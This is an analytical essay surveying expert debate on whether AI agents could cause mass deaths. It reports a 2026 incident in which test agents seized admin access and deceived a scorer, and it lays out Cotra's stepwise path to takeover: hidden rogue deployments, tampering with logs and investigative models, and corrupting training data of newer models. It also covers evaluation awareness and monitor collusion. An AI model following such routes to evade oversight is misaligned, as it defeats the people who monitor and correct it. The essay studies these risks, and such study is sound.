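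Cotra expects this problem to grow as AI companies hand more of their research to agents. Agents already make odd mistakes, so an employee who finds a strange error will probably suspect sloppiness before sabotage. And a person who reviews the work of a dozen agents, each with a dozen helpers, has little time to follow up small contradictions.

Testing a model before release may not solve this. Amodei reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised when it was being tested in some of Anthropic's evaluations. When researchers in another experiment altered a model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Amodei wrote in September that people still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside these models, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*.

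Kraus suggests using cheap, fast AI models to check the memories, outputs and emails of more powerful ones. He also expects that billions of competent agents might exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and that some could help people resist it. Amodei answers that AI systems share training methods, and perhaps a handful of underlying models, so they may all fail in the same way. If two monitors each miss 10% of sabotage attempts, together they would miss 1% if their weaknesses are unrelated, but could still miss 10% if they are identical copies.

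Kraus's proposal therefore works best if the monitors differ from one another and from the agents they watch. Kraus notes that even imperfect monitors could prevent widespread collusion. We can already see people handing work over to AI agents, but the claim that they will fail to notice a large and lasting betrayal is a prediction.

### Serious harm could come before a clear warning

Cotra fears that the July attack might be the clearest warning people ever get. The agents did sophisticated work but barely accounted for the humans who might be watching. After some agents gained administrator rights at OpenAI, they acted so conspicuously that security staff noticed and shut them down.

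Cotra suspects that this carelessness was specific to the test. The agents had read a paper describing an automated scorer, so they concentrated on fooling one. If the paper had described human reviewers, they might have tried to keep quiet and watched the staff's messages for signs of suspicion. This is plausible, since the same models can discuss human relationships with some skill, but it is untested. The investigators could not repeat the test under different conditions because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

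Kraus expects plenty of warnings before superintelligence arrives. These may include job losses, scams and perhaps attacks with biological weapons, and public alarm could push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks, but Kraus thinks this claim is too sweeping to accept without much more evidence.

The summer's events support both sides to some extent. A single harmless incident prompted a public investigation and calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading companies. But the first accounts misunderstood why the agents had attacked. Platformer's writer thought they wanted the test answers, when most were trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. Correcting the mistake took three specialists with access to OpenAI's records, even though the agents had not been trying to hide from people.

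### From a hidden deployment to control of a state

In a post published in late August 2026, Cotra described how agents might go from breaking rules inside an AI company to taking power. With the detail she added in the interview, the path has five steps:

1. Agents inside the company gain the ability to start other agents and launch some that no person knows about. This is what METR calls a rogue deployment. The motive could be trivial, such as getting more help to cheat on a test. Cotra imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 hidden agents using a small share of the company's computers.
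2. The hidden agents compromise the systems that are supposed to detect them, for example by tampering with logs or misleading the AI models that staff use for investigations.
3. The company keeps training better models, and the hidden agents recruit them. They might send a new model instructions or corrupt its training data to make it loyal to the group.
4. Employees hand over more and more research and daily operations to AI. The group eventually controls the company and the development of later models.
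5. By then governments and armed forces depend on those models, which puts the group in a position to seize what Cotra calls hard power.

Cotra's six-month forecast concerns only the first step. She thought leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027. She did not predict that they would do it by then, and she gave no date for a takeover. In the interview she added that agents might already have this ability, and that a dramatic improvement in company security could delay it.

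In her most quoted sentence, she wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The 50% was a comparison with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, not a probability. At that time, a single agent might alter a test to make its own work pass. Since then there had been a large jump in the number of agents involved and in their cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She thought another jump of that size could give agents a strong motive to set up a hidden deployment.

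Something close to the first step has already happened. Platformer quotes OpenAI's report that between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, argued that the public evidence did not rule out a hidden deployment after that, although he doubted that there had been one. The later steps are much more speculative, and in the post Cotra calls them plausible without giving a probability. Two people could find every step plausible and still disagree by a factor of ten about how likely the whole path is. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the path would have a 33% chance, while at 50% per step it would have a 3% chance.

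Motive is probably the weakest part of the path. Agents that want a better test score have no obvious use for an army. Cotra argues that hidden groups that protected themselves and recruited smarter models would last longest, so a group's aim could shift over time from cheating to keeping itself going. This resembles natural selection and could happen, but the July agents worked together for only days and provide little evidence about it. People would also have to miss the group for a long time. Cotra doesn't think the path depends on very rapid AI progress, because hidden agents could wait, but she accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to find them.

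### Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover

In September, Amodei warned about a different event. He feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might exist between March and September 2027. He thought it could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that one operator controls, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

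The forecast depends on that greater capability and on AI continuing to improve at an accelerating pace. TechRadar left the greater capability out of its quotation, which makes it sound as if the July agents themselves could have caused a catastrophe. Amodei also described what a swarm might be able to do, but did not say that an attack was likely. The damage he named was financial, and it would exceed the $100 billion threshold in the LEAP survey even if nobody died.

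Several specialists interviewed for Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* were sceptical. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed lax security and negligence, as Sundararajan had. Amodei could accept that explanation, because a more capable swarm would still be dangerous if companies remained negligent.

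John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected more directly that few places in the world could host the best models, because they need huge data centres. A model therefore can't reappear on someone's laptop after its developer shuts it down. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, replied that an agent could rent or steal time on a cloud provider's machines, where its developer couldn't shut it down.

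Thickstun is right about hardware, but a botnet doesn't require every hijacked computer to run the model. Agents in one data centre could direct millions of ordinary machines. Defenders would then have a few large targets to find and disconnect, so Thickstun's point is a better reason to doubt that the takeover would last than to doubt that it could begin. It is a weak objection to Cotra's path, in which the agents stay on the company's own computers.

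Amodei used the forecast to argue for a slower pace of development. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

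Amodei is still far more optimistic than MIRI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices could make it very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers make things worse and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that careful work will be enough for far more powerful systems.

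### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) defend the most extreme version of the case, claiming that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their claim is about future systems. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training would almost certainly give a superintelligence strange goals, and that hardly any strange goals would leave room for people. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains this with their comparison to orangutans. Most people wish orangutans no harm, but people destroy their forests because they want the land. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, but they think humanity would predictably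 lose, as an amateur would against the chess program Stockfish.

The chess comparison assumes much of what it is meant to prove. Chess players start with equal pieces, but in a conflict with AI, people would start with control of the power stations, factories and armies. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI could persuade, pay or blackmail people to act for it. They point to a chatbot that asked its audience on X for money and ended up with more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This shows that software can get money from willing people, which is much easier than overcoming determined opposition.

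Their confidence depends even more on the belief that developers will get only one real attempt. Safety methods may work on systems too weak to kill everyone and then fail on the first system that can, just as a spacecraft may pass every test on Earth and break down near Mars. Kraus asks why the break should be so sharp. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people could not tell a correct solution from a wrong one. They may be right about some solutions, but 90% confidence requires them to be right about nearly all.

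The book describes a fictional AI called Sable that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when its takeover begins. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The mathematical ability arrived quickly, which gives some support to the book's premise of rapid progress, but it came without Sable's ability to take over the world.

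### Bengio's more moderate case

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has long warned about extreme risks, though he does not treat disaster as the default outcome. He signed a statement that the world should make it a priority to keep AI from causing human extinction, and should rank that danger with nuclear war and pandemics. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, he cautioned against waiting for a single moment when AI becomes generally intelligent. Because models are strong in some areas and weak in others, he wants evaluators to assess their ability and intent one skill at a time.

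Bengio's immediate concern is autonomy. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports his warning that agents need to be much more reliable before people trust them to work alone for hours or days with passwords and internet access. He also warned that agents become harder to predict when they interact, though he called the evidence early. A few months later, more than a thousand agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate.

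This case requires only that people give agents access to important systems faster than the agents become reliable. It doesn't depend on superintelligence or on an AI with a single fixed goal. Commercial pressure should make companies fix frequent, visible mistakes, because customers will refuse to use agents that keep failing, but it is much weaker against failures that are rare or that the agent conceals. Bengio's remedy has a similar difficulty, because evaluators can measure a model's intent only if the model behaves the same way during the test as it would outside it.

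## The case that the danger is overstated

Most people who think the danger is overstated accept that AI agents cheat, deceive and break into computers, but doubt that this will lead to mass death. Their simplest complaint is that alarmed forecasters treat a possible disaster as a probable one. Business Today reports that contributors to MIT Technology Review disagreed on this point. One saw no realistic way for AI with present abilities to kill everyone, while another replied that some developments once dismissed as speculative have become plausible. Both can be right, because the first was talking only about present abilities. A sceptic who wants to rule out later disasters needs an argument that also applies to much more capable agents.

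### Extinction needs several failures in a row

In October 2026 The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, published an article by a builder of autonomous systems. It listed five things that would all have to happen before AI could wipe out humanity:

1. Agents become vastly more capable than today's.
2. They gain power in the physical world.
3. Technical safeguards fail.
4. Institutions fail.
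5. People fail to step in.

The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its five links, as with Cotra's five steps. It is about 33% if each link has an 80% chance, 3% at 50%, and 0.001%, or one in 100,000, at 10%. That range includes both LeCun's estimate and Hinton's, so the list alone doesn't show that the risk is small.

The calculation is more useful in reverse. For the whole chain to have a 10% chance, its steps must average about 63%. If this list of steps is right, anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade must therefore believe that a typical step is more likely than not. Those steps include the failure of governments and of everyone who could shut the agents down. People who think each step is only possible should give a much lower estimate.

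The usual reply is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying works only if each figure is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened, and people tend to judge each step on its own. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A common example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver suggested a 50% chance for each, which gave Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump's win doesn't by itself refute that forecast, but the stages weren't independent, because a candidate popular enough to survive the early ones was likely to survive the later ones too.

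A common cause could link the failures in the AI chain in the same way. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progresses too fast for anyone to keep up. If it does, each of the five links is 90% likely, and if it doesn't, each is 10% likely. Each link still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is about 30%, compared with 3% if the links were independent.

The effect is even larger when each link looks unlikely. If the runaway world has only a 10% chance, and each link is 91% likely in that world and 1% likely otherwise, then each link is 10% likely overall. The whole chain is still about 6% likely, roughly 6,000 times the 0.001% found by treating the links as independent.

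Correlation can also lower the risk, because one failure may provoke repairs elsewhere if people notice it. Suppose every link in the chain starts at 50%, but a visible failure of technical safeguards halves both the chance that institutions fail and the chance that people don't step in. The probability of the whole chain then falls from 3% to 0.8%. The summer's break-ins had some of this effect, leading to an outside investigation and calls for a slowdown.

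A second reply is that there are several routes to disaster. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes two in setting out the argument it criticises: superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, or it might gradually gather enough power and resources to control the future. Safeguards against a sudden attack might do little to prevent a slow loss of control. But extra routes change the estimated risk much less than a common cause does. Four equally likely routes can at most quadruple it. Four separate chains with a 3% chance each give a total of about 12%, and four at 0.001% give 0.004%.

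People who are worried about AI also break the risk into a chain of steps. In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Breaking the problem into steps shows which step people disagree about, without favouring either side.

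A researcher at the policy institute RAND described in Scientific American how a team tested whether AI could kill every human through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. The team set aside the question of motive and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, though not completely impossible, and that nuclear weapons could not do it. This is a good reason to give the second link a low probability, at least for literal extinction.

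On the fifth link, Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* points out that AI needs electricity, cooling, specialised chips and technicians, so in most scenarios people could stop it by cutting off one of these. OpenAI's staff did shut down the July agents, but only after noticing them, and Cotra's path to a takeover depends on agents that nobody notices. The article also suggests that a truly intelligent system would recognise its dependence on people and act cautiously. That is reassuring only while the dependence lasts, because the same reasoning would lead a hostile system to wait until it no longer needed people.

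The remaining argument is a strong case against concluding that agents will probably kill everyone just because agents broke out of a test. It is much weaker against predictions of fewer deaths. It would take far fewer steps for a disabled hospital network to lead to fifty deaths, because that requires neither vast new abilities nor any failure of government.

### Ability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, focus on the link between ability and power. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is the most developed alternative to the idea of AI as a superintelligent species. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades and under human control.

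Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think safety depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Loss of control requires a capable system to gain power and then act against people. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give the system good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from gaining power. They also doubt that AI would be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI tools of their own.

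They expect people to stay in charge partly because adoption is slow. A new method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work before they can use it well. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they showed up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around electricity. The game-playing program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because any mistake made while learning on a public road could hurt someone.

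The slow process also filters out unsafe systems. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner switches it off and the maker redesigns it. They think a system that misreads instructions this badly would never get the chance to run anything important.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect ordinary safety engineering to work for AI agents. The principle of least privilege limits each program to the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system that crosses a set limit, and simpler, more reliable programs can monitor the more capable ones. Companies have a commercial reason to use such measures. Waymo, which was cautious with its self-driving cars, did far better than Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. Where carelessness doesn't hurt a company's business, Narayanan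 and Kapoor want regulators to penalise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because they think research could show whether the true risk is zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either 0% or 100%, and better measurements settled the matter. The comparison is a good argument for researching misalignment, but it doesn't show what people should do before the results are in. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that people can set aside a category of risk by calling it speculative. It also disputes that control is enough without alignment.

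In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% also expects humanity to survive in the median case, so the essay can be right about the most likely future without showing that 10% is too high. They also leave out military AI, one of the more obvious ways software could kill people.

The July attack is a serious test of the argument, with mixed results. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was still testing them, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories was no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected agents trained to pursue a single score over a long period to be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings,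 yet agents that fit this description fairly well kept up an intrusion for days. In the argument's favor, OpenAI did withdraw the main model, roughly as the paperclip example predicts, and proper use of least privilege might have kept the agents from reaching so much. The agents also gained power only over computers, and nothing in the attack shows that they could have turned it into power over people.

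Narayanan and Kapoor refined the framework twice in 2026. In May, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they stressed that their argument about misuse had never relied on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The danger from attackers depends on whether a new ability helps attack more than defence, and on how well society can absorb the damage. They wrote that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk, and that they did not expect the transition to be smooth by default. Like an attacker, an agent acting without permission doesn't need to wait for anyone to adopt it.

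The second refinement concerns self-improvement. In 2025 they had written that their argument for slow impacts would apply however fast AI methods improved. Narayanan (2026) said in a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and still thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The condition is important because Amodei's warnings are about this kind of discontinuity. The text of the talk appeared three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

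*AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice may be right but disputes their reasoning. It argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is fair. Gradual change gives people more time to respond, but whether they can control the result depends on how they use that time.

### Today's models may be the wrong kind of machine

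LeCun goes much further than Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports an interview in which he also called Amodei "deluded". *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he attributed the summer's incidents to leaky sandboxes. Some parts of his wider case are stronger than others.

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. LeCun thinks they are very limited and cannot lead to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), a French report on a lecture in September. His start-up, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative called JEPA, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings to predict how they will change. He therefore has a commercial interest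 in the claim, though he held similar views before he founded the company.

The progress of 2026 has weakened this reason. In October, the Korean report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) described LeCun as saying that current AI only reproduces human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are large. An agent needs software skills for hacking and for much of AI research, and AI had solved a few famous open problems in mathematics by September, as The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026) noted. An agent with a poor grasp of the physical world could still encrypt a hospital's records, even if it might be unable to run a laboratory or a robot army.

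A second reason is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* summarises LeCun's view that this desire comes from evolution and that nobody has to build it into a machine. This is a good answer to films in which robots resent their makers, but a poor one to the argument from instrumental goals. An agent with no desire to dominate can still take control of a server because doing so helps it achieve another goal.

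LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets. Aviation became safe over decades as investigators studied its accidents. AI developers could learn from small accidents in the same way, and gradual progress would give them more to study. But the comparison assumes that engineers know how to write and test safety standards, and they are still working these out for deceptive agents.

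The sceptics disagree about how well training can stop language models from giving dangerous answers. LeCun said that developers can fine-tune models not to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, called such training "extremely brittle" as a defence against misuse and thought the problem was probably impossible to fix. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor want to rely mainly on other defences, such as email filters and the checks that suppliers make before selling biological materials.

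### Large estimates can rest on thin arguments

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, examines the evidence behind published estimates of existential risk in his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*. He finds that the decisive step in the argument often has the least support, and he worries that estimates stay highest where the arguments are hardest to check.

Carlsmith's report is one of Thorstad's examples. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but he denies that this establishes the much stronger claim that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering all of humanity. Small businesses find money useful, but hardly any try to take over the economy. His paper *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* makes a related criticism of mathematical results that some researchers cite to support the stronger claim.

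In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad questions runaway self-improvement, arguing that ideas become harder to find as a field advances and that a single slow stage can hold up a whole process. For instance, the number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips is about 18 times what it was in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will make the next one harder, and growth may slow instead of exploding.

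The best reply to Thorstad's argument comes from the same chip example. Chips kept improving because companies kept adding researchers, and an AI company could add a great many by running more copies of its model, though whether that works depends on how good the copies are at research. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* listed early evidence from two case studies under the title "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". But Amodei thought in September that AI had already drastically sped up its own development. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, but the speed of research in 2026 makes it hard to dismiss one on theoretical grounds.

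Thorstad's criticism of the estimates holds up better, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do this year. But showing that someone has poor reasons for saying 10% doesn't show that the right answer is 0.01%, since a very low number needs an argument too. Other work by Thorstad questions how much good it would do to reduce existential risk. That question matters for budgets but doesn't change the chance that agents kill people.

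### Media attention and likelihood

Das complained to ABC News that the press hypes existential risk more than its likelihood warrants. Some analysts in the same report gave as one reason for their doubts that warnings of a society-wide attack are usually vague hypotheticals. That fairly described much of the coverage, but it fits Cotra's five-step path less well because she names the actors and the order of events.

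Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, shares Das's annoyance. In September, Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) answered that nobody needs to worry about that scenario. But he also defended Coxon against personal attacks and agreed with some of his claims. Marcus thinks AI is already doing harm and that constant talk of the end of the world has made the situation worse.

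On that timescale, the LEAP experts' forecasts are much closer to Marcus's view than to Coxon's. Even assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast was a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, and extinction must be less likely. News reports overstate the risk when they present extinction within five years as the mainstream expert view.

But how much attention a danger deserves depends on its severity as well as its likelihood. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI causes extinction by 2100. Multiplied by eight billion people, that comes to about 30 million expected deaths. LEAP's superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an event that causes fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage. If that event killed exactly fifty people, the same calculation would give 35 expected deaths. Das could reply that the 30 million figure depends entirely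 on a tiny probability that nobody can check. That is a good reason to distrust the figure, but the risk of extinction would still deserve some attention.

Das may also be right that coverage of extinction draws attention away from other dangers. Readers who have heard a lot about extinction may know nothing about the risk to hospitals with out-of-date software, even though an attack on one is easier to imagine and a hospital manager could do something about it right away.

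### Forecasts that have already failed

Both camps have made predictions that turned out wrong. In 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 language models were answering such questions correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's impact on real software engineering appeared modest. About a year later, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies.

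Some sceptics have changed their minds. One, who writes The Intrinsic Perspective, was alarmed about AI early on but grew doubtful after GPT-4 because the models wrote and thought badly. In September he said he had got several critically important things wrong. He pointed to the summer's mathematical results and break-ins, and called on voters and politicians to take control away from the companies.

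Some earlier fears about AI have not come true. The former OpenAI engineer whom Newport met in 2023 expected runaway self-improvement within months, and it didn't happen. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Withholding it was more a precaution than a forecast, but it made later warnings easier to dismiss.

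People have often overestimated how quickly AI would change the economy, too. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer Yascha Mounk recalls a now-famous figure in Silicon Valley who pointed at a green field in 2017 and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. Amodei's warning of a "white-collar bloodbath" hasn't come true yet either. In May 2026 US unemployment was still below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable.

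Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance in both areas is already close to the limit. The prediction is still open, and it is important to the sceptical case because they count on the absence of superhuman persuasion to make AI easier to control. An AI that raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers would cast doubt on their reasoning, but it wouldn't strictly refute the prediction, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

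These examples are too few and too hand-picked to show which camp predicted better. In them, sceptics mostly underestimated what models would learn to do, while people who were alarmed mostly expected AI to change the world sooner than it did. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and power. That distinction is least reassuring for harms that require little more than ability and an internet connection.

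## The case that the main danger is misuse and careless deployment

A third group agrees that AI could kill many people but thinks the public debate is about the wrong cause. They expect the deaths to come from people who direct agents to do harm, from faulty systems in critical jobs and from weapons, rather than from machines with aims of their own. Most of the causes that LEAP's forecasters had in mind are of these three kinds.

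### Malicious people already have a motive

The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that human misuse is more likely to cause disaster than an AI that turns against people. Cotra has to explain why agents that want a better test score would come to want an army, but some people have always wanted to kill strangers, and most of them lacked the means. If a billion people used AI and one in a million of them wanted to commit mass murder, there would be a thousand such users, and a disaster would require only one of them to find a capable system that complied.

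The technology journalist Franzen (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He believes an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value human existence. This is a weak argument, since plenty of intelligent people have committed atrocities. He also thinks people could fight a hostile AI with other AIs of similar power. That resembles Kraus's proposal for AI monitors and has the same weakness, because systems trained in similar ways may fail together.

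A more basic difficulty is that misuse and misalignment require much the same abilities. An agent that could design a pathogen, order the materials and hide from the police on a terrorist's behalf would have every skill it needed to do the same because of a bad goal it had picked up in training. Anyone who expects catastrophic misuse therefore can't dismiss misalignment on the grounds that AI will be too weak. They have to argue that capable systems will rarely have harmful aims. That claim is defensible because murderous people exist and a murderous AI is still hypothetical, although the July attack showed that harmful methods are real.

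The remedies can also conflict. An agent that always did what its user wanted would be perfectly aligned with that user, but it would also help a poisoner. Developers therefore train models to refuse some orders, which teaches them to defy people in certain cases.

### Obedience and authority

*The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that obedient AI may be more dangerous than rebellious AI. The title refers to the spaceship computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew to protect the mission. People are bad at stating exactly what they want, and a system that pursues the stated goal quickly and at scale may achieve it in a way they would never accept. For example, an agent told to end poverty might redefine poverty or eliminate the poor.

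The commentary's real examples are less deadly. They include trading algorithms that set off a market crash, YouTube recommendations that promoted misinformation, and military simulations in which drones might cut a communication link that blocked their mission. Brookings also calls the core problem "misaligned optimization", which removes much of the contrast with the first camp. The argument works well against people who fear that machines will become conscious and hate us, but MIRI's case never depended on either.

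Narayanan and Kapoor recommend circuit breakers like those in financial markets. The commentary raises the good objection that, although these work on simple trading programs, an agent could learn to stay just below the limit that triggers them.

Two Indian specialists told The New Indian Express in September that the danger lies in the authority people give to agents. K Ramarao Kanneganti, chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, compares an agent to a cleaner who is allowed to enter a house only by the front door. If the door is locked, an older system stops, a more capable one looks for a spare key, and a still more capable one may try another way in. Karthik Vaidhyanathan of IIIT-Hyderabad gives the example of an agent told to cut a company's computing costs that shuts down systems the company needs. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he wants organisations to limit each agent's access. Much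 of this view's appeal is that a hospital, for example, can limit access today without knowing anything about an AI's aims.

### Risk rises with the control people hand over

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument about authority most systematically. It defines five levels according to how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines. The last column of this table applies the levels to the kitchen assistant.

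| Level | What the model controls | What people still control | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | The program displays a shopping list that the model wrote |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | What each path does | The model sends a request to the recipe page or the shop page |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out | The model picks the search terms for a product |
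| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist | The model searches, compares and orders until the basket is full |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, because it writes and runs new code | Nothing | The model writes a program to get round a broken checkout page |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how giving up control to AI agents affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They found benefits as well as risks, but the risks to safety, security and privacy grew at every level of autonomy. Steps that are safe separately can be harmful in combination, and an agent may devise a process that bypasses a safeguard. People could die if that safeguard protected them, as it would in an autonomous surgeon or a missile system. At the first four levels, developers can still block dangerous actions because they control the code that the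 agent can use. They can't do this at the fifth level, so Mitchell and colleagues oppose building such agents and favour systems that leave people some control.

It supports this with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. An automated system with authority to retaliate might have started a nuclear war.

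Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, research and news reports, but did not measure how often each level causes harm. Their work therefore supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy, but can't show by how much. The July attack fits their warning about the fifth level well. But their proposed ban has become harder to apply, because agents that write and run code are now ordinary products, and whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on how firmly its constraints hold. Giving up control also doesn't always raise the risk, because a machine can be safer than the person it replaces, as the record of driverless cars suggests.

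### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harms and near harms from AI in use. Volunteers submit news stories and other documents, and editors review them. By mid-November 2026, its entry numbers had reached the 1,800s. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger because software finds and labels the news stories. It listed about 18,857 incidents and hazards in early November, up 29% since early May. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* sorts 1,600 entries from the AI Incident Database by cause and severity, so it isn't an independent count.

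These totals count incidents, not deaths. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) grouped the 148 entries added to the AI Incident Database from May to July. The groups included scams and impersonation (27 entries), political influence (25), vehicles, robots and other physical systems (18), and agents and cybersecurity (11). The OECD list includes a Japanese pizza chain's unauthorised cartoon adverts. It also classes a self-driving vehicle's near miss with a schoolgirl in Singapore as an incident, although the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm.

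The databases give some support to the third view. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents people caused intentionally rose between 2021 and 2025, while the share caused by weak or unreliable systems fell. But about half of all reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, so the trend is better evidence about fraud than about killing.

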